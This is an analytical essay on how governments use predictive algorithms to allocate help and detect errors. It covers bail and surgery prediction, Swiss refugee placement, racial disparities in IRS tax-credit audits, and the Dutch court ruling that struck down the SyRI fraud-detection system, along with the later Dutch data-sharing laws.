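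Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about 15,000 dollars and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who dies within the year. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. They estimate that if the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk of death gave up their operations to other eligible patients, Medicare would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect 158 million dollars. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four out of five of those who gave up their operations.

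Kleinberg and colleagues list the length of unemployment as an umbrella problem for the worker, who could use a forecast to decide how much to save and how to look for a job. An office choosing whom to send on a course also has a rain-dance problem, because it needs to know whether the course works.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that algorithms could also save money. Officials often don't serve the right people first, though the case for expanding a programme usually assumes that they do. In New York City, judges jailed about 10% of defendants who posed almost no risk while awaiting trial, and released nearly half of some groups whose risk of missing court or reoffending was as high as four in five. A simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut detentions by up to 40% without increasing crime or missed court dates.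 Assuming that judges would capture only a quarter of this gain, Ludwig and colleagues estimate a saving of 34.5 million dollars a year, so an algorithm that cost less than that would pay for itself. They recommend that governments do more research on such tools, but not that they adopt them everywhere at once. The original bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, also warns that the gains depend on being clear about how a prediction leads to a decision and what the decision is meant to achieve.

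The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Accuracy is worth the most in decisions such as surgery and jail, which do serious harm to the wrong person. The cost rule also favours prediction when it is nearly free, and a model built on an agency's existing records can cost far less than a hundred new caseworkers. Even a rough model helps a lot in an office whose staff rank people poorly. The German results count against spending heavily to improve a model that already works moderately well.

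The best evidence that prediction can help people without extra capacity comes from Switzerland, where the government decides which canton each refugee will live in. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases that the Swiss migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. For a random half, an algorithm recommended the canton where it predicted the best fit. For the others, the recommendation approximated the existing procedure. Placement officers did not know which kind of recommendation they were seeing and could overrule either. Each canton received the same number of refugees from each half, so the algorithm could not send everyone to the places with the most jobs.

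Over the first three years, refugees placed under the old procedure had work in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 4.3 points. At the end of the third year, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of cases without the algorithm, and the share was 5.2 points higher with it. The effect was close to zero for people who arrived in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted the labour market on which the researchers had trained the model.

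The trial measured employment, whereas the German study measured only whether an office would have found the right people. But Bansak and colleagues had an easier problem in one respect, because everybody in the trial got a place somewhere and the algorithm was designed to maximise total employment, not to target the people with the worst prospects.

### Who gets left out when places are few

Ranking also affects how much help each group gets. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating scarce places. Under strict ranking, the office serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. With weighted shares, it reserves a fixed share of places for every category, and categories in greater need get larger shares.

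They illustrate the difference with October 2024 figures from the homeless shelters of a large North American city, supposing that the city ranked families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. Refugees were more likely to be in families. If the city could house only 5% of people in shelters, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, so a refugee's chance would be 26% higher. An arbitrary split of 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would narrow the gap to 13%, but some families would wait longer.

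A difference of 1.1 percentage points looks small to an official, but a person waiting for a home is more likely to notice that others have a 26% better chance. When help is scarce, the ratio between two groups' chances can change a lot while the difference in percentage points stays the same. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If a slightly larger budget adds one point to both, the gap is still 39 points, but the first group is now only about 20 times as likely to get help.

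Moon and Guha describe these relative gaps as explosive under strict ranking. That is true for a group with hardly anyone near the top of the list, but the gap in the shelter figures is milder. It peaks when all the places go to families and stays at that level if the city has even fewer places. Adding enough places eventually closes the gap because everyone gets one. A more accurate ranking may not close it, since it may only identify the favoured group more precisely.

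An agency could also direct help to whole areas instead of ranking individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical model by Shirali and others in which targeting individuals works better than targeting areas only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high.

### The goal changes the answer

The German study fixed its goal in advance and examined how to reach it. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues treat the goal as a choice, along with how many people to serve, what data to collect and how much help to give each person. For every combination, they calculate how much good the best possible targeting would do, and they call the result a welfare surface. An agency can find its position on the surface and see which change would bring the most improvement for the money.

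They applied this to newer German records, sorting the information about jobseekers into five groups: personal characteristics, the six weeks before unemployment, the last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency. Past dealings with the agency, which include earlier spells of unemployment, benefits and training programmes, provided most of the gain from prediction.

The personal characteristics include gender, age and whether someone is German. An office that can rank people nearly as well without them would struggle to justify using them, because the GDPR requires an organisation to process no more personal data than its purpose needs. Leaving nationality out does not guarantee equal treatment, though, because someone rejected by employers for having a foreign name will have a longer record of unemployment. The researchers also linked data from several official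 registers, which employment offices do not yet use in linked form in their daily work. Before they could, the GDPR's purpose limitation rule would require a legal basis for the new use.

A second example, from Ethiopia, shows how much can depend on the goal. Agencies that give cash to poor households often estimate poverty from a short survey. The survey costs about 13 dollars per household, and the transfer in this example is 100 dollars a year. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues used survey data on 4,694 households to simulate a programme that had surveyed 20% of households and could pay 5% of them.

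If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, giving money to more households is much more effective than surveying more of them, but it costs about eight times as much per household. The simulated programme's balance between the two turned out to be about right.

They then replaced that goal with a standard economic measure in which money is worth more to people who have less. With the setting they chose, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household living on half as much. This reversed the advice. Telling the very poorest from the merely poor now mattered a great deal, and a planner with a small budget should spend much of it on surveys first.

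The German measure works like the first Ethiopian goal, since finding someone who will be out of work for 13 months counts as much as finding someone who will be out of work for two years. An office that cared more about people facing the longer spell would need a different measure, and a better model might then be worth more than the German results suggest.

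## US tax audits: how the choice of target changes who is audited

An agency's goal also affects which people it picks, and researchers have measured this effect in American tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, audited about one in every 190 returns for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Their study, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, used about 148 million returns, 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers picked at random. Much of the difference came from the kind of error the IRS had chosen to look for.

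### A tax credit that the IRS checks by mail

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) adds to the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, meaning the government pays out any credit left after cancelling the person's tax. Someone who owes 300 dollars in tax and qualifies for a credit of 2,300 receives 2,000. About 31 million households get the credit, which costs 64 billion dollars a year and is the largest cash programme in the American safety net.

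The amount of the credit depends heavily on the number of children. For 2014 the maximum was 496 dollars for a worker without children and 6,143 dollars for one with three or more. A child must be related to the claimant in a specified way and live with them for more than half the year, which can be hard to prove when parents have separated. About a quarter of the money goes to people who do not qualify or who claim too much. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, many of these errors are honest mistakes by people confused by the rules.

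Claimants of the credit account for 40% or more of the IRS's audits of individuals. For 2014 the IRS carried out 94% of these audits by mail, asking claimants for documents to support their returns. In two thirds of cases it did so before paying the refund, so the family had to wait for it. If a claimant does not reply in time, the IRS generally refuses the credit. Claimants can appeal the result, but they cannot find out exactly why the IRS picked them, because it keeps its selection methods confidential to stop people from gaming them.

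A program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited claims without an examiner looking at them first. It applies rules and risk scores to the return and to other records, such as birth records and custody decisions.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Since neither the IRS nor the researchers knew anyone's race, they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The calculation starts from the share of Black people in the population and adjusts it for each clue:

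odds of being Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

Each ratio compares how common the clue is among Black people and among others. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88, or 0.136. If someone's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common, and the neighbourhood five times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 4.1, a probability of about 80%.

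The method assumes that the three clues are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Treasury economists checked the method by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where people had stated their race. The estimates followed the stated race fairly closely. Only the Treasury economists handled names, and the other researchers received anonymous results.

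Elzayn and his co-authors then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts a return with an 80% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer as four fifths of a Black taxpayer's return and one fifth of someone else's. This understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, those who are Black face more audits. The second fits a straight line to audit rates plotted against the estimated probability and reads each group's rate off one end. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they are poorer. Both conditions held in North Carolina, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the second gives 1.71% and 0.36%.

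Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other people. But in the researchers' main calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% of the gap arises among EITC claimants, though other methods put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. By the lower estimate, the IRS audits 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants.

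### Why the comparison needs random audits

To explain the gap, the researchers had to work out whom the IRS would have audited if it had chosen differently. They could not learn this from ordinary audits, because the IRS learns the true tax only on returns it has examined, and it examined most of those because they looked suspicious. Suppose it has audited 10,000 claims with doubtful children and only 50 from self-employed people. A model trained on these records would learn very little about the self-employed, and nobody would know how many of the self-employed people it had not audited were honest. Similarly, the phone company could judge its campaign only by looking at customers it had not called.

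Each year from 2010 to 2014, the IRS's National Research Program drew between about 13,500 and 15,500 returns at random, sampling some groups more heavily than others, and examiners checked them almost line by line. Because the researchers knew each return's chance of being drawn, they could weight it to represent a known number of returns in the whole population. They could then rank the returns by any rule, simulate auditing those at the top, and add up the errors the examiners had already found. These random audits burden people under no suspicion, but they reveal errors that ordinary audits miss.

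### Two targets and two results

In a hypothetical example, Ann and Bob have both received too much in tax credits. Ann received $5,000 too much by claiming children who live mostly with their father. Bob, a self-employed builder, hid most of his income, so he received $3,000 too much and also owes $15,000 in tax. The IRS would audit Ann first if it ranked claims by overclaimed credits, but Bob first if it ranked them by total underreported tax.

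Elzayn and his co-authors simulated both rankings, each in two versions. One version assumes the IRS knows every error in advance, which is impossible but shows where the errors are. The other uses a model trained on the random audits to predict errors from information the IRS has when it chooses which claims to audit. In every simulation, the IRS audits 1.45% of EITC claims, as it did for 2014. The rates by race use the lower estimate of the gap, and the dollar amounts are annual.

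| How the IRS chooses | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | | |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Largest predicted total | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
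| Largest actual total | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Differences in underreporting do not fully explain why the IRS audited Black claimants more often. Their errors tended to be somewhat larger, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants with errors of the same size. The very largest errors were disproportionately on other people's returns, so if the IRS had known every error and audited the largest, it would have audited Black claimants less than half as often as others. Having to rely on predictions does not explain the gap either, since choosing returns by predicted total underreported tax also leads to fewer audits of Black claimants.

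The gap reappears when the target changes to overclaimed credits. Choosing audits by predicted overclaims produces almost the same audit rates as the IRS's actual choices, which is one reason to think the IRS was pursuing this target. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is also meant to find people who do not qualify for credits. The researchers could not publish the real formulas, so their account of the IRS's objective rests on this kind of evidence.

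The two targets pick out returns with different mistakes. Among claims with the largest credit errors, 80% included a child whom the claimant had no right to claim, and 27% involved underreported business income. Among those with the largest total errors, the figures were 27% and 86%. A credit error cannot exceed the maximum credit, but there is no such limit on the income that someone can hide. Errors about children appear on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that fewer Black couples are married, and the rules can prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. Other claimants are about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1% who hide the most business income.

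Prediction errors widen the gap. If the IRS knew the true credit errors, the audit rates of the two groups would differ by about 1.1 percentage points, but with predictions they differ by 1.75. Missing records may be part of the cause, because the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of designing the commercial health-care score to predict cost instead of illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, but would have made up 46.5% if equally ill patients had received equal scores. The researchers contacted the developer, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced the gap in illness between Black patients and others with the same score by 84%. In 2024 the US health department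 made providers that receive federal money responsible for discrimination through such tools. It also told them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or similar facts as inputs. The score in the 2019 study did not use race, so a provider that looked only for such inputs would have missed it.

The IRS case differs because the IRS had decided to pursue credit errors themselves, rather than use them as a rough substitute for something else it wanted to measure. Congress does not require it to put these errors ahead of other unpaid tax, but the frequent audits of claimants go back to a political deal in 1997. The Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding, which House Republicans had put in question.

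### What an audit could be for

Cost is the most obvious argument for the existing target. Auditing a claim with substantial business income costs about $370 in examiners' time, compared with about $23 for other claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS says it has shifted towards simple mail audits of EITC claimants because its resources are limited.

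Whether the new target saves money depends on whether the person deciding can increase the audit budget. If Congress pays for the same number of audits with the new target, the cost rises by $121 million and the IRS finds $1.8 billion more, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. But if an IRS manager has only the original $13 million, examiners can do about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits. At the average yield, they would find about $400 million, far less than the $2.3 billion they find by sending letters about children. The best tenth of the audits would yield more than the average, but probably not the roughly six times as much needed to match the letters.

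A compromise would be to keep the existing mix of simple and business audits and rank claims within each kind by total underreported tax. In the simulations, this led to more audits of Black claimants than the unrestricted ranking did, but the racial gap in audit rates was smaller than under the IRS's actual choices.

These yields are all too high, because they leave out the cost of appeals and overheads and count tax that the IRS may never collect. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's internal accounts to estimate that an additional dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes brings in 5 dollars, while one spent on the top tenth brings in more than 12. On those figures, an IRS that wanted revenue would move auditors away from EITC claimants altogether.

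The IRS also tries to avoid auditing people who have done nothing wrong. It measures this by the no-change rate, the share of audits that bring in no additional money. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, criticizes this measure because the IRS counts an audit as a success when the claimant does not reply or sends too little evidence. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS plans new audits from past results, it could keep choosing the kinds of people who do not reply, whether or not their claims were correct.

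An equal burden could mean at least two things. One is that people with similar levels of noncompliance face a similar risk of audit, as IRS officials have said they should. The actual selection fails this test, as the comparison of people with equal errors shows. The other is that each racial group is audited at the same rate. The new target, total underreported tax, fails that test because predicting it leads the IRS to audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. The model also exaggerates the difference between the groups, since auditing the people who actually owe the most would justify a ratio of only about two to one.

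Audits also deter misreporting by people who have not been audited, but the existing target would give self-employed people who knew the audit rates little reason to fear hiding income. The IRS audited 0.96% of claimants with substantial business income and 1.46% of other claimants, although business income accounts for most of the largest errors. Audits can also discourage people from claiming a credit they are entitled to, and a revenue total does not show this loss.

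### Why recovered money is not a profit

A firm that earns 5,000 dollars at a cost of 23 makes a profit of 4,977. If the IRS recovers 5,000 dollars from a claimant, the money moves from the claimant to the Treasury, and the country as a whole is no better off. The audit also uses up the examiner's time and the claimant's. Elzayn and his co-authors cite estimates that a mail audit takes a taxpayer 30 hours on average and costs 643 dollars, including the value of that time but not the stress or the wait for a refund. On these figures, the claimant bears nearly all of the real cost.

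The transfer can still be worthwhile. Let *R* be the money recovered, *g* the value of a dollar in public hands, *t* its value to the taxpayer, *c* the agency's cost and *h* the taxpayer's. The gain to society is then

(*g* − *t*) × *R* − *c* − *h*.

With 5,000 dollars recovered and costs of 23 and 643 dollars, the audit breaks even when a public dollar is worth about 13 cents more than the taxpayer's. It might well be, since the government would otherwise raise the money through other taxes. But a dollar matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, so the audit is harder to justify for Ann than for Bob. The welfare agency's threshold formula also ignored this difference, because it counted every recovered euro as a gain.

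Revenue per audit does not measure three good reasons to enforce the rules. Enforcement deters others, it is fair to people who pay what they owe, and the law gives Ann no right to keep money she should not have received.

### What the IRS has done since

Elzayn and his co-authors first released their findings in January 2023. LA Focus' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers* quotes an IRS statement that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues" instead of EITC overclaims. The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023.

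The most visible change was a fall in the number of audits. The division that handles most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit started 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a cut of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration. Fewer audits meant fewer Black families with frozen refunds. But if the IRS had halved audits and chosen people in the same way, rates of 3% and 1% would have become 1.5% and 0.5%, and a Black claimant would still have been three times as likely to be audited.

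The IRS also began using a new scoring model within the Dependent Database for returns it processed in 2024, and planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to find claimants who do not qualify for credits, which improves the prediction without changing the target. The other, which began in August 2024, selects claims with doubtful business expenses and checks them by mail to keep costs down. This second pilot follows the study's suggestion much more closely, and the IRS expected its first results in June 2025.

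TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity, although a 1998 law makes fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers a standard for judging its employees. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate a no-change rate that excludes people who never replied. GAO still listed all six as open after its January 2025 updates.

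The agency then lost much of the staff it would need for more complicated audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports 17,517 audit and collection workers in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Audits brought in 6.5 billion dollars in fiscal 2025, down from 10 billion the year before. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) adds that the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, and that its division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no new ones from March to September 2025. That division has the kind of expertise needed to check business income, though it does not run most EITC audits. However, Treasury officials say in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* that revenue from all enforcement,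 most of which comes from unpaid bills and not from audits, rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026.

IRS audits fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026). The IRS also uses artificial intelligence for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid in error rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. With more errors in credits and fewer examiners to find them, the IRS has a stronger incentive to return to cheap audits by mail that check claims about children.

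## SyRI: a Dutch court weighs fraud detection against privacy

American taxpayers cannot find out exactly why the IRS picked them for an audit. Dutch households were in much the same position with the System Risk Indication (SyRI, after its Dutch name, *Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the government used to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. A group of civil rights organisations took the state to court over SyRI in March 2018 and won on 5 February 2020. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted most of the government's arguments about the need to fight fraud but struck down the law.

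### The practice came before the law

In 2003, several Dutch agencies agreed to use joint "intervention teams" to tackle benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. In 2005, a project called Waterproof began matching water companies' consumption figures with other records to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, since very low water use can suggest that nobody lives at an address. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment known as the "black box", where they also developed risk profiles until 2010.

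Agencies had shared data in this way for some years before the minister agreed to write the practice into law, according to testimony to a parliamentary inquiry published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2023). SyRI's legal basis dates from January 2014, and a decree with the detailed rules followed that September. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 of the 160 intervention projects used SyRI or a forerunner.

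The law allowed the pooling of files from municipalities, the tax office, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate, the employee insurance agency (UWV) and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays state pensions and child benefit. It listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, property, debts, fines, pensions, permits and benefits. Health insurance data could show only whether a person was insured. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found it hard to think of any personal data that would not fit the list. The government replied in the Staatscourant (2014), the official gazette, that the labour inspectorate would name the type of fraud and justify the data it combined for each new risk model.

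### How SyRI produced a risk report

Two or more agencies applied to the social affairs minister, stating the goal of their project, the data each would supply and the risk model they wanted. If the minister agreed, a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the model.

The state explained the scoring only during the court case. The model gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and a total above a fixed cut-off counted as a "potential hit". For example, a household that received a single person's welfare benefit and a married couple's healthcare allowance might get 50 points for that rare mismatch and 20 for a more common discrepancy. With a cut-off of 60, it would be a potential hit. Rarity alone is a doubtful sign of fraud, because a clerk's typing error can be just as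 rare. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model and used indicators that had worked in practice, but it did not show the judges how.

The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report on each of these to the agencies, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked. The report stayed in a register for up to two years. It could not by itself justify a penalty, so an agency still had to investigate.

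Between 2015 and the judgment, agencies started five projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reported that four local authorities had used the system. The claimants told the court that the projects had been unsuccessful. The judges did not examine the results, but the government later conceded that SyRI's effectiveness was unproven.

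### The steps of Article 8

Two well-known authors joined the case, but the judges rejected their claims because neither could point to any sign that SyRI had processed their data. Most of the people SyRI affected would have had the same trouble, since the law did not require anyone to tell them about such processing. The organisations could sue because Dutch law lets them act for a general interest. The Netherlands Trade Union Confederation (FNV) joined on their side.

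Both parties agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed over how seriously. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning whose workings are hard to trace. The state said that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had not given them the model or any other information they could verify. They accepted ministers' assurances to parliament that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but observed that the law would allow it. They also held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person even if no investigation followed, since it could stay in the register for two years and be passed to the police.

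An interference with privacy must also have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them. The judges did not decide whether the SyRI legislation met this requirement. They followed the European Court of Human Rights in *S. and Marper* (2008), a British case about police storage of DNA and fingerprints, where the safeguards mattered both to the quality of the law and to whether the interference was necessary. If the safeguards are too weak for the interference to count as necessary, a court need not decide whether the law is clear enough.

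Nobody disputed the aim of protecting the country's economic well-being, but the claimants denied that there was a pressing social need for SyRI. The court agreed with the state that there was. The state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and 1 billion euros, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The judges added that fraud undermines the solidarity on which a publicly funded system depends. The claimants argued that stricter checks on applications would solve the problem, but the judges found too little evidence that this would make SyRI unnecessary.

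These sums measure the fraud, not how much of it SyRI could find. The judges thought European case law did not oblige the state to prove beforehand that the system worked. That standard is reasonable for a new tool but generous for one that officials had been using, in some form, for about a decade.

### Where the state lost

The remaining question was whether the law struck a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion on privacy. The judges accepted that it contained safeguards, such as coded data, a closed list of agencies, limits on storage and a duty of confidentiality, but found it too opaque and too hard to verify.

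A household in a SyRI district might never learn that the agencies had scored it. The minister had to announce each project in the official gazette, which few people read, and municipalities could choose to send residents a letter. Nobody had to tell people about a risk report on them, although they could ask to see the register. Someone who found a report could not easily contest it without knowing the indicators, the points or the cut-off. The judges reasoned that people whom the model had cleared should also be able to follow what happens to their data.

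The judges accepted that the law's purposes were specific enough, and even that cooperation over so many areas could be justified, but they objected to combining those purposes with so much data and so little review. Each agency decided for itself whether its files were necessary. The tax office could judge that it needed to supply incomes, and the municipality addresses, without anyone asking what the joined file would reveal about a family. The national steering group's advice to the minister was not binding, and its members were bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate sat in that group, could take part in projects and also chose the final suspects.

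The state had assessed the privacy risks once, when it made the law, and saw no need to repeat the assessment for each project. The judges asked why it had not assessed each one, since there were only five, but the state gave no satisfactory answer.

### Poor districts and possible discrimination

The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The minister had earlier defended this approach as a way to improve living conditions there and to offer care to people who avoid it. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court in a brief of a threat to human rights, especially those of the poorest.

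The claimants argued that searching only these districts would confirm their reputation. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households, 30 of which are committing fraud. If investigators check 200 homes at random in one district and none in the other, they can expect to record six cases in the first and none in the second. SyRI's rules required agencies to report their results so that the inspectorate could adjust the model. Those adjustments might have carried the distortion into later searches, and the rules included nothing like the IRS's random audits to correct it.

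The judges did not find that SyRI discriminated, and they said that using it in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But with so much data, they saw a real risk of links based on low income or an immigrant background. Nobody could tell whether the safeguards removed that risk, because the indicators were secret. Human analysts checked for mistakes before issuing reports, but the judges considered this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret. The possibility of bias therefore counted as a reason for transparency, and the claimants did not have to prove that bias had occurred.

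### Would openness help cheats?

The state said that it had to keep the model secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. Some adjustment would be welcome, for example if a claimant heard that agencies compare bank balances and declared her savings instead of cheating. The danger is that other claimants might hide their savings better.

How easily people can escape detection depends on the indicator. Someone who knows that officials look at water use can leave a tap running, but altering the wages an employer reports is much harder. Some indicators were already public. The government had told parliament it might look for couples registered at separate addresses, bank balances that suddenly grew and people with several lock-up garages. The judges mention no evidence that anyone had used this information to escape detection.

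The argument also did not justify keeping everything secret. A list of exact points and cut-offs might help people cheat, but a study showing how the inspectorate validated the model, or how many of the people it flagged were innocent, would not. The state could have given the sensitive parts to an independent reviewer. Researchers measured whom the IRS audited without publishing its formulas. The Hague judges wanted insight into the model or, failing that, other legal safeguards to compensate, but they did not insist on full publication.

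The costs in the earlier welfare example show when secrecy is worthwhile. Suppose an agency flags 100 claimants, 40 of whom it has overpaid, and considers telling all 100 what raised their scores before it investigates. If ten of the 40 use the warning to hide the evidence, the public loses 1,800 euros on each of them, the 2,000 it would have recovered minus the 200 for the check. Each of the 60 honest claimants who sends in a document that settles the matter saves 1,200 euros, 200 for the check and 1,000 in harm. Telling people is worthwhile if more than 15 of the 60 can clear themselves.

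Secrecy looks far better to an agency that ignores the harm to honest claimants. Such an agency would save only 200 euros for each one who cleared themselves, so more than 90 would have to do so for disclosure to be worthwhile, and there are only 60. If disclosure let nearly all the guilty escape, secrecy would be better even with that harm counted, but the state would need evidence that this would happen.

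The state's reason for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the Convention, which requires a clear legal basis so that people can regulate their conduct. The state feared they would do something very close to that. A claimant has no right to advice on hiding savings, but she can reasonably expect to know that, for example, renting a garage may lead to a visit from an inspector.

### What the ruling left standing

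The court ruled that the SyRI article and its decree were not binding, but it left in place the neighbouring article that lets the same agencies exchange data to fight fraud. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and they distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had let agencies match a limited set of data using objective criteria. An agency could therefore keep scoring claimants if it used fewer records and could justify its criteria.

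The judges also rejected the claimants' demands that the state publish the models from two projects and that all the data be destroyed. They refused to order publication partly because the administrative courts offered a separate procedure for that. They did not decide whether a risk report was the kind of fully automated decision that the GDPR generally forbids.

The state did not appeal, so the judgment became final and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. In April 2020 the state secretary for social affairs said the state had not appealed because SyRI lacked safeguards and had not been proven to work, according to a government memorandum that the Dutch senate published with a later bill (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

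### New rules for sharing data

Parliament has continued to let agencies combine their data. A new law on partnerships between agencies took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists the four existing partnerships the law covers, none of which is a general search for welfare fraud. One traces criminal or untaxed assets, one protects the integrity of the financial sector, one fights organised crime in the regions, and one handles complex cases such as domestic violence.

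Several rules in the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) correspond closely to the SyRI judgment. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain to the public the patterns and indicators it uses, or the logic behind them. It may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check, and a person must review each result before it leaves the partnership. Reports of outside audits go to the data protection authority. If agencies that pursue organised criminals can explain their indicators in public, a welfare office should be able to do so too.

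The act is weaker on independence. Each partnership must have a committee to assess whether its data processing is lawful, but the participants set up the committee themselves and it only advises, much like the steering group that the judges had found inadequate. Partnerships may also keep personal data for five years, compared with two under SyRI. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the FNV union and the national council representing benefit claimants feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, and that the data protection authority opposed several drafts. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1* adds that the Council of State eventually found that its requirements had largely been met.

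The act also allows new partnerships, including ones against large-scale or systematic misuse of public funds, a purpose close to SyRI's. As first passed, it let the government create them by decree unless parliament objected. A second act a week later strengthened parliament's role. According to the Council of State's advice in the Staatscourant (2023), that proposal let the minister act alone only in urgent cases.

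### From finding fraud to finding unclaimed benefits

The bill that would formally repeal the SyRI article would also let UWV, the SVB and municipalities use one another's records to find people who are missing out on benefits. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's draft decree, *Besluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW*, replaces the SyRI chapter with the rules for this, under the same chapter number.

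A mistake here usually means that someone receives an unnecessary letter. The government nevertheless accepts that the practice may seriously intrude on private life, and the draft would use far less data than SyRI did. It names the records that agencies may exchange for each benefit and requires them to delete what they collect within twelve months. The SVB would use UWV's income records to find pensioners entitled to an income supplement. Encryption would prevent the SVB from seeing the incomes and let UWV learn almost nothing about the pensioners. This method might not suit every fraud check, but it lets agencies compare files without opening them to each other.

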